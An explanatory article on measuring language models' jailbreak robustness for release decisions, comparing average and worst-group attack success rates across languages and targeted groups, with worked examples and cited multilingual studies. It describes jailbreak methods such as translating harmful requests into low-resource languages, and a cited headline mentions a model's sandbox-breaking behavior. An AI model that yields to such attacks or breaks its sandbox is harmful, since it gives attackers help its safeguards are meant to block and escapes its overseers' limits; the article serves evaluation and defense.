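# Worst-group or average jailbreak robustness as the basis for releasing a language model

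## What does it mean to judge a model by its worst group?

Jailbreak robustness is how well a language model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get harmful help from it. The same model may serve a programmer writing in English, a teenager asking about drugs and a shopkeeper writing in Lao, and its safeguards may not hold equally well for all of them. A developer deciding whether to release the model can judge the safeguards by how well they hold on average or for the group where they are weakest, and the two measures can lead to opposite decisions.

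A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, grades jailbreaks partly by how much they unlock, from a narrow jailbreak that unlocks a single behavior to a universal one, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. A developer who waited until no jailbreak worked would therefore probably never release a model, so developers have to decide how much failure to accept and for whom.

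### Safeguards and the release decision

Developers stack several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to decline dangerous requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) describes such a filter, or classifier, as a small AI system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests or answers. Account controls limit who can use which version, and staff search past conversations for patterns of misuse.

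Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released to the public in September 2026, describes one of these filters. A probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A separate language model then checks what the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

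Each layer added around a model changes its measured robustness, so the figure that matters for release is the one for the set-up users will get. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests with no filters running, 94.67% of the answers did not help with the harm. Adding the system prompt used on claude.ai raised that figure to 99.53%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0% to 0.34%.

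Developers also have options between unrestricted release and no release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms: Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos, for organizations that apply for access. When Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Developers can also adjust the filters between versions. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it considers the safeguards just as robust.

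Taking a model away from only some of its users can be harder. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after learning of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

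### The average rate, the worst-group rate and the gap

To measure robustness, testers send a model a set of attacks and pass its answers to a judge, a person or model that labels each answer as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer under stated conditions. Some researchers report the defense rate, which is one minus the attack success rate.

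Both figures count successful attacks without weighting them by severity. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that the jailbreak got Fable to reveal. An attack that yields only what less capable models can already provide adds as much to the rate as one that yields a working weapon. Comparing groups by their rates therefore makes sense only when the attacks aim at similarly serious harms.

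A group, for this purpose, is a set of people or requests that testers compare with others. Let $p_g$ be the share of all use that comes from group $g$, and $r_g$ the attack success rate in that group. Then:

$$\text{average rate} = \sum_g p_g\, r_g \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group rate} = \max_g r_g$$

The gap is the highest group rate minus the lowest.

A published average may not weight groups by their share of use. The Fable 5.1 card pools Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian into one figure, which is a share of test prompts, so each language is weighted by its number of prompts. Pooling can also hide differences between languages. If every language supplied a seventh of the prompts, six languages at 97% and one at about 81% would produce the same 94.67% as seven languages at 94.67% each. The uneven split is invented, but no reader could rule it out from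 the pooled figure alone.

The gap in defense rates between groups is a poor release standard by itself, because a model can protect every group equally badly. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with nearly 44,000 attacks that ask for hateful text about 16 minority groups. The version of Alibaba's openly available Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) defended against 2% of the attacks, and its defense rate hardly varied across groups (standard deviation 0.004). The version with 32 billion parameters defended against 16%, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Its defense rate was 31% for attacks targeting Black people, but 7% and 8% for attacks targeting people with mental and physical disabilities, respectively.

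The large model does better than the small one even for people with disabilities, but its gap between groups is wider, so choosing by the gap would favor the small model. The small model's results are even because it lets through about 98% of attacks on practically everyone, which Brito and colleagues call artificial parity. Judging by the gap is also risky in practice, because a developer can close it by making the best-protected group worse off.

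### Two models, three groups

Suppose a developer has two candidate models, X and Y, and three groups of users, each writing in a different language. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Share of use | Attack success rate, model X | Attack success rate, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| Group B | 9% | 3% | 4% |
| Group C | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| Average rate | | 2.37% | 4.01% |
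| Worst-group rate | | 30% | 5% |
| Gap | | 28 points | 1 point |

The average for X is 0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 30%, or 1.80 + 0.27 + 0.30 = 2.37%. For Y it is 3.60 + 0.36 + 0.05 = 4.01%. A developer would release X based on the average but Y based on the worst group.

It helps to turn the percentages into counts. If 100,000 attack attempts follow the shares of use, 2,370 succeed against X and 4,010 against Y. Choosing Y spares group C 250 successful attacks, and costs group A 1,800 more and group B 90 more. That is a steep price if a success does the same damage wherever it happens. (The counts assume that attackers spread out as ordinary users do, which stops being true once they switch to the language where the safeguards are weakest.)

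The two measures disagree about which model is better only because group C is small. If C's share of use grew while A and B stayed in the same ratio to each other, the two models' averages would be equal at about 7%, and above that Y would be better on both measures. A developer whose estimate of C's share is several years old, or comes from a country where few of C's speakers live, could get the average wrong by enough to change the decision.

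The maximum also ignores differences outside the worst group. Suppose a third model, Z, has a rate of 5% in every group. Its worst-group rate is the same as Y's and its gap is zero, but it protects A and B less well than Y does and protects C no better. A developer who looked only at the maximum would have no reason to prefer Y.

A developer can use both measures by setting a floor, a minimum level of protection that every group must reach before release, and then choosing the passing model with the highest average. With a floor of 90% defense, X fails on group C, while Y and Z pass and Y has the higher average. With a floor of 65%, all three pass and X has the highest average, so the hard part is deciding where to set the floor.

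### Three roles a group can have

Groups A, B and C write in different languages. A group can also consist of people whom harmful output targets, or of users whom the answers may hurt. These roles need different tests, and it is not safe to assume in any of them that the group with the highest rate is the one harmed.

When groups are defined by the language or dialect people write in, the group with the highest jailbreak rate is not necessarily the group that gets hurt. Brito and colleagues cite work from 2023 that found models considerably more robust in English than in low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training, however many people speak them. Suppose a model's jailbreak rate is highest in Lao. A criminal writing in Lao obtains working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and uses it on a hospital in Ohio. The hospital's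 patients bear the harm, though hardly any of them speak Lao. If the criminal had asked for a fraudulent message in Lao instead, the victims would probably have been Lao speakers.

People targeted by harmful output may never use the model, so a tester who wants an average over targets has to weight them by something other than their share of use. Brito and colleagues gave every target about 2,000 prompts in each language, but real attackers may not spread their requests so evenly. The group with the highest attack success rate may therefore not be the one that receives the most abuse. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, attacks on Black people succeed 69% of the time and attacks on people with physical disabilities 92% of the time. If attackers sent 1,000 requests against Black people and 100 against people with physical disabilities (invented volumes), the model would write 690 hateful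 texts about Black people and 92 about people with physical disabilities.

A model's answers can also harm the users who receive them. In one test scenario for Fable 5.1, the model declined to name the injection dose a user had asked for, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly on purpose and flagged many answers like this for their procedural detail, including ones that discouraged drug use. Whether such an answer does damage depends on who reads it. Suppose nurses receive flagged answers in 10% of their conversations on the subject and people with a drug dependence in 3%. The nurses are the worst group by rate, but most of them will be unharmed, and the injuries will happen among the people with a drug dependence.

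A developer who wants to judge a model by its worst group first has to say which role the grouping describes, then check that the rate in that grouping is related to who is harmed. One request can belong to several groupings at once. For example, a request in Portuguese for abuse aimed at disabled people counts toward both the rate for Portuguese and the rate for disabled people as targets. A model may have similar rates across languages but very different rates across targets.

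### Where the idea comes from

The same problem occurs in much simpler machine-learning systems. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed a waterbird on land. A model can do well on such data by using the background instead of the bird. When trained in the usual way, to minimize average error, the model classified 97.3% of new images correctly overall but 60.0% in its worst group. A model that sorted celebrity photographs by hair color got 94.8% right overall and 41.1% in its worst group.

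Sagawa and colleagues defined worst-group risk as the largest expected loss in any group, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. If a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and any other answer has a loss of 0, worst-group risk is the worst-group rate given above. They arrived at the definition by asking how badly a model could do if the proportions of the groups changed. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model does worst when all the data comes from its worst group.

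Someone deciding whether to release a model can therefore treat the worst-group rate as the highest average the model could reach, however its mix of users changes, as long as the rate within each group stays the same. If model X became popular with group C, its average could rise from 2.37% toward 30%, while model Y's could not exceed 5%. The same researchers also trained models to do better in the worst group, which is a separate task from measuring worst-group performance.

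Judging a model by its worst group requires a list of groups, and the list may leave out the people the model serves worst. *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2021) proposes a pre-deployment test that doesn't require named groups. The evaluator chooses a minimum size and computes the average loss in the worst-served part of the population that is at least that large. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, whose errors varied significantly between combinations of age and race in ways that neither age nor race alone revealed. They connect the approach to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favors arrangements that do the most for the worst-off group.

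When the minimum size is 100%, the result is the average rate, and it moves toward the worst-group rate as the size shrinks. In the invented example, groups B and C make up the worst-served 10% of use, and their combined rate is 5.7% under model X and 4.1% under model Y. The two models tie when the minimum size is 18% of use, with X better above that size and Y better below it.

The evaluator can also reverse the calculation by setting the highest acceptable rate and finding how small a part of the population can be before its rate may exceed that limit. With a limit of 5%, model X stays within it for every part larger than about 12% of use, and model Y stays within it for parts of any size, including group C.

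## How can jailbreak success be compared fairly between groups?

If a model's attack success rate is 20% in Swahili and 10% in English, its safeguards may be weaker in Swahili, or the testers may have made more attempts in Swahili, mistranslated some requests or used a judge that reads Swahili badly. Such errors matter more if a developer bases release on the worst group's rate rather than the average. An error in the rate of a group that accounts for 1% of use hardly changes the average, but it can determine which group has the highest rate and how high that rate is.

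### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense if the two probabilities are of the same kind of outcome and each rate estimates its probability accurately. Their example of an invalid comparison is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid. They write about comparing models and attack methods, but their reasoning applies equally to groups of users.

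The meaning of a jailbreak success rate depends on the threat model, a description of the attacks that the test represents. It specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and knowledge of the model. To compare a model's rates in Hausa and English, testers therefore need the same definition of harm, mix of requests and number of attempts in both languages. They also need Hausa prompts that ask for the same things as the English ones, and a judge that is equally accurate in both languages.

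Attackers who write in Hausa may want different things from attackers who write in English, so evaluators must choose whether to test both languages with the same requests. Using the same requests shows whether the safeguards work equally well in both languages, while using requests typical of each language shows how much harmful help each group of attackers would get. Either is reasonable to measure, as long as nobody compares a rate of one kind with a rate of the other.

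### Unequal numbers of attempts

Many testers try a request several times and count it as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. A tester who tried each English request once and each Thai request ten times would report 3% for English and 26% for Thai, even if the safeguards were equally good in both.

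Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%, gave the first method 392 attempts at each request and the second only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without any jailbreak. One of their judges, a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, flagged no harmful answers in the baseline test. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, it flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

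Matching the number of attempts may still not be enough, because successful jailbreaks can be spread differently over the requests. Suppose that in English 3 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do, while in Thai every request succeeds 3% of the time. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 3% in both languages. With ten attempts, it is still 3% in English but rises to 26% in Thai.

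The consistency of a model's answers to the same prompt seems to vary by language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each prompt. The answers were most consistent in English and more often a mixture of safe and unsafe in low-resource languages. A test with one attempt per request could therefore miss a gap that a persistent attacker would find. To address this, testers can report each group's jailbreak rate after one attempt and again after, say, ten.

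### Requests that change in translation

Many multilingual tests use requests translated from English, so a poor translation changes what the model has to refuse. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that government AI institutes and offices ran together in ten languages. One English request was to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", so a model that complies in Malay is helping with a milder request.

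Zhang and colleagues found a worse case in MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The Bengali version mistranslates a question about hot-wiring a car as one about warming up a car. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, labeled 57% of the Bengali answers unsafe even though the translated question had nothing to do with theft, so the error makes Bengali look less safe than it is.

For the same study, native speakers rated 945 of the MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found noticeable problems in 11%, including 40 translations that were poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt difficulty that remained after accounting for each prompt's difficulty in English and each language's overall difficulty. Bad translations seem to distort a few prompts badly and have little effect on most. Those few can still matter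 when jailbreak rates are low. If a judge marks every answer to three bad translations out of 315 as harmful, the measured rate rises by nearly one percentage point, and the DeepSeek model in the study had a rate of only about 3%.

An accurate translation can also fail to test anything. In the joint exercise, a Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with it broke no rule there. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts that were unexpectedly hard in one language, and the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a request for a US Social Security number in Bengali.

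One remedy is to adapt the requests to local conditions. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test for seven African languages, includes 100 harmful prompts in two versions, one translated directly and one adapted to African settings. For example, a request about cheating in online exams becomes one about named school exams in Uganda.

GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers, averaged over the seven African languages, rose from 2.9% on the direct translations to 11.4% on the adapted prompts. The English rate also rose, from 1% on the original prompts to 7% on the adapted ones. With matching prompts, the gap between the African languages and English therefore grew from about 2 points to about 4. Comparing the adapted African-language prompts with the original English ones would have given a gap of about 10 points.

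For DeepSeek-3.2, the same change narrowed the gap from 19 points to 8. Its average rate in the African languages rose only from 19% to 20%, while its English rate rose from 0% to 12%. With 100 prompts in each version, none of these figures is very precise, but they are enough to show that adapting prompts does not consistently widen or narrow the gap.

Adapted prompts also differ between African languages because translators replaced Nigerian cities with Kenyan ones, for example. Direct translations are better for testing whether the safeguards work equally well, while adapted prompts are closer to what people in each place might ask. If a gap appears with both, the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it.

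### Judges that err more in some languages

Suppose the true attack success rate in a group is $r$. If the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true jailbreak success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge correctly flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. So even when a judge is equally accurate for two groups, testers need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake for each group.

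If they do know, they can correct the rate by solving for $r$:

$$r = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}$$

For the first model this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, which is 50%. To estimate $t$ and $f$, people have to label a sample of answers in each group. With a very poor judge, where the correction would be most useful, $t$ is close to $f$, so the correction divides by a number near zero and becomes unreliable.

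The joint exercise shows how large these errors can be. Institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using a third model as the judge, and people then checked its verdicts. The judge and the people disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean and no more than 5% in the other four languages. Japanese had the highest rate even though plenty of Japanese text is available for training, so the amount of text in a language doesn't determine how reliable a judge is in it.

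In the Japanese study, the judge missed many unacceptable answers but raised no false alarms. Out of 400 answers from one model, people found 81 unacceptable and the judge flagged 41 of those. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. The judge thus caught about half of the unacceptable answers from one model and 37% of those from the other. If it had caught every unacceptable answer in English, the failure rate in Japanese relative to English would have appeared to be about half its true level or less. A worst-group standard that relied on this judge could therefore easily have failed to identify the worst group.

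The judge and the people disagreed most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. Other disagreements had more to do with the setting. When asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition, a model wrote about a hero called Caleb in English and one with an Afghan name in Farsi. The judge accepted the English ballad but rejected the Farsi one for endorsing illegal weapons.

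A disagreement rate does not show what the judge and the human labelers disagreed about. In French, they agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of tasks but disagreed more often about whether it was a refusal. The human labels are also imperfect. The Japanese team reported that labelers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have drawn them toward agreement. In Korean, four reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another, and one changed earlier verdicts on a second reading.

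Newer judges have similar trouble in other languages. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers and compared the majority verdict with GPT-4.1's. The two agreed on about 80% of the answers in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. Using Gemini 3.5 as the judge instead raised agreement in Amharic only to 63%, and using Claude Opus 5 raised it only to 60%. Both lowered agreement in Swahili.

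Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that use low-resource languages on three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when they used the language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. When they read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A tester who searched for refusal phrases would have concluded that attacks in these languages almost always succeed.

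The definition of success matters within a single language too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 English answers and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. With one judge, the rate was 4.4% for the older model Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. With another, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because that judge counted refusals that mentioned bombs as successful attacks. A human annotator's labels gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%.

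Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on testing models with attacks and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. They recommend stating the definition and checking the judge against a small sample that people have labeled. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report a judge's errors separately for each model they compare. The equivalent for comparing groups is to label a sample from every group, since a sample in English alone would not have revealed the problem in Japanese.

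### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give an irrelevant answer, or deflection, that neither refuses nor helps. A judge that sorts answers only into harmful and safe will usually count a deflection as safe. In the joint exercise, for example, the Telugu annotator noted that many answers were labeled "harmless" because they had nothing to do with the question.

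Akinode and colleagues use three labels: jailbroken, refused and deflected. Averaged over 16 models, 15.8% of answers to English prompts were jailbroken, 78.1% refused and 6.1% deflected. In six African languages, the figures were 17.2%, 62.7% and 20.1%. The attack success rate, which is the percentage jailbroken, differed by less than two points, but refusals were about 15 points lower in the African languages and deflections were 14 points higher. In an extreme case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate was 2.1% in English and 2.4% in the African languages, while its deflections rose from 21.9% to 44.0%.

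(The English figure may be somewhat high. Part of the test consists of prompts that people first wrote in English, and the researchers discarded any that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. That filter may have left prompts that work particularly well in English.)

Labels from native speakers show how much deflection can affect which group is identified as the worst. They cover five models' answers to the same 50 harmful prompts. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of non-deflected answers that were harmful.

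| Language | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected | Jailbroken, leaving out deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 59% |

Amharic has the lowest attack success rate of the six languages, but the highest when deflections are excluded. Swahili then has the lowest by a wide margin. The last column is only a rough guide, because the requests a model understands may be easier or harder to refuse than those it does not. Still, it is hard to credit the safeguards for Amharic's low attack success rate when the models refused fewer than one in six Amharic requests.

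Researchers can use harmless prompts to check whether a model deflects because it understands a language poorly. GPT-5.2 deflected 12% of harmless prompts in English, 24% in Yoruba and 29% in Amharic. These prompts contained nothing to refuse, so the higher rates in Yoruba and Amharic suggest that the model has trouble with those languages.

Akinode and colleagues also report a combined failure rate that counts both deflections and jailbroken answers. This seems too strict for a release decision, because an attacker who gets an irrelevant answer has gained nothing. But this protection may disappear as a model gets better at the language. On the prompts written for African settings, xAI's Grok-3 deflected about 50% of the Amharic requests and its successor Grok-4.3 about 27%. The attack success rate in Amharic rose from 13.1% to 18.4% between the two models, although it fell in the other African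 languages tested on both. A low attack success rate with many deflections is therefore a reason to test the language again after every upgrade.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Even with equal attempts and a good judge, a gap can have several causes. The model may be less robust in one language, the language may make every request harder to handle, or a few prompts may behave oddly. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses one set of answers to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

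$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first pair of parentheses holds the robustness of the model and the second the difficulty of the prompt. The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's basic robustness.
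- $\delta_{jL}$ is how much that robustness changes in language $L$. A negative value means the model is less robust there than in English.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that language $L$ adds to every prompt.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is any further difficulty that this particular prompt has in language $L$.
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

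For English, the researchers set $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ to zero, so $\theta_j$ is in effect the model's robustness in English, and the other terms describe departures from it.

In an invented example, a prompt has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and a model has $\theta = 1.5$. In English, the chance of a safe answer is $\sigma(2 \times 1.0)$, or 88%. Suppose that in another language the model is slightly less robust ($\delta = -0.2$) and every prompt is slightly harder ($\gamma = 0.3$). The chance drops to $\sigma(2 \times 0.5)$, or 73%. If this prompt also has its own gap in that language ($\tau = 0.7$), the chance drops to $\sigma(2 \times -0.2)$, or 40%.

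The answers alone do not determine all of these values, because adding 0.5 to $\gamma$ for Thai and subtracting 0.5 from $\tau$ for every Thai prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. The researchers therefore need anchor prompts, which they can assume are equally hard in every language after allowing for the language's general difficulty. Anchor prompts work like questions shared by two versions of an exam, which let examiners put both sets of marks on one scale.

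To find anchors, Zhang and colleagues dropped prompts where nearly all or almost none of the answers were safe. From the rest, they took the 40 that behaved most alike in English and the other languages. They assumed that $\tau$ is very close to zero for these prompts, but not necessarily exactly zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls most values of $\tau$ toward zero but allows a few large ones.

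The method depends on choosing good anchors, which the researchers tested on simulated data. In both tests, half of the prompts had gaps of their own, so about 50% of anchors chosen at random would be faulty. With the method, 27% of the chosen anchors were faulty when the gaps followed a realistic pattern, but 60% were faulty when every gap made the prompt harder. If translation made a large share of prompts harder in the same way, the method could therefore mistake their shared problem for a property of the language.

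Similarly, raising $\gamma$ for Thai and every model's $\delta$ for Thai by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. So when all models do badly in a language, the answers can't show whether the language is hard or the models are weak in it. This hardly matters for a release decision, because the attacker gets the harmful answer either way. A developer should subtract a gap only when it comes from the test itself, as with the Bengali question about the car.

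### When English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to 16 language models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 for Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, the attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference was largest in the versions that do not reason before answering, at 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models often had their highest attack success rates in Swahili or Javanese, which fits many researchers' expectation that safeguards are weakest in low-resource languages.

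The figure of 22 overstates how widespread the pattern is, because configurations of the same model behave much alike. With one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. The DeepSeek model's rate was about 3% overall, so it can have differed only slightly between languages. Grok supplies most of the evidence and also raises the pooled figures. In those figures, English is the least safe of the ten languages, even though most configurations do worse in some other language.

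Grok's jailbreak rates may have been lower in the low-resource languages because it failed to understand them, as many models did in TukaBench. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages. It found such signs in about 4% of the Javanese answers and less than 2% of the Swahili and Bengali ones. Leaving these out, along with answers that the provider's systems had blocked, raised the Javanese rate from 15.4% to 16.1% and the English rate from 22.0% to 22.3%. English was still more than 6 points above the three low-resource languages. The check may have missed answers to a subtly misread question, but there would have to be a great many of those to close the gap.

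A weak judge could also create the pattern by missing harmful answers in Swahili. It would have to miss about a third of them while catching every harmful answer in English. This is possible in principle, since the judge in the joint exercise missed at least half of the harmful answers in Japanese. GPT-5.2 agreed with both human evaluators on all 30 Swahili answers they checked, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate, and 30 answers is a small sample.

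Comparing the model families gives better evidence. The same judge scored GPT and Grok models on the same translated prompts, but ranking the languages by jailbreak success gave opposite orders for the two families. A bad translation or a judge that is less accurate in Swahili should have shifted both families' results in the same direction, unless the judge's errors also differ between models.

The result held up only partly on a second set of prompts. English was again the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, but these included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than in the first set. So English can be a model's least safe language, though which models this applies to depends partly on the prompts. A developer who assumes the worst group must be a low-resource language, and tests only those languages, could miss the group with the highest jailbreak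 success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the statistical model by hiding part of the data and measuring how well it predicted the missing answers, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they hid a whole language, the statistical model scored 0.875, against 0.701 for a prediction based only on each language model's overall rate. When they hid a whole family of language models, it scored 0.834, below the 0.863 for a simple table of how often other language models answered each prompt safely in each language. Results from a few languages can therefore help developers predict how a language model will behave in a language they haven't tested, but a developer with a new kind of model has to test it first.

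## How much does robustness differ between languages and dialects?

Researchers first measured very large differences between languages in 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and labeled the answers by hand. GPT-4 helped with under 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

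Later papers often quote a higher figure, 79%, which counts a request as broken if GPT-4 helped with it in any of those four languages. This figure allows the attacker four attempts, while the English figure allows only one. Counted the same way, the rate was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource languages, so the difference was still large. If success in one language had been unrelated to success in another, the combined rate for the four low-resource languages would have been 84%. The actual rate of 79% was close to that, so a request that GPT-4 refused in Zulu often worked in one of the other three.

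GPT-4 seems to have understood Hmong and Guarani poorly. About two thirds of its answers in each language were unclear, and it often only identified the language or translated the request into English. It helped with 86% of the Hmong requests that it answered clearly, a higher share than in Zulu.

Yong and colleagues considered attackers who use a translator, but people who write in their own language can also get weaker protection. Also in October 2023, Deng, Zhang and colleagues published *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, for which they built the MultiJail prompts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports their finding that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content, even when users did not intend to attack the model.

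### Smaller gaps in newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 newer models and collected 81,900 answers. The rates of harmful answers were high in both groups of languages and differed by only 2.3 points. The models answered harmfully 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

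Three models account for all of that difference. Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points worse in the low-resource languages, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B was 9.4 points worse and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points worse. The other ten models were, on average, very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. The gap was half a point or less in either direction for GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

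Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024, and its gap was only 0.7 points. The tested versions of Llama 3.1 and EXAONE 3.5 are also small and from 2024, so age and size alone may not explain their gaps.

Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference of 2.3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. That p-value is hard to reconcile with 81,900 answers, because the difference would be more than six times its standard error if each answer counted separately. The difference is therefore probably real, but it comes from a few models.

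Pooling the models can also hide opposite patterns. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same prompts, found that some model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

MultiJail also leaves out the languages that worked best for jailbreaking GPT-4. Lee and colleagues classify Bengali as low-resource, but Yong and colleagues classified it as mid-resource and found that GPT-4 helped with 13% of requests in Bengali, compared with 53% in Zulu. A test that included Bengali but no lower-resource languages would have missed most of the problem in 2023, and could miss it in future models.

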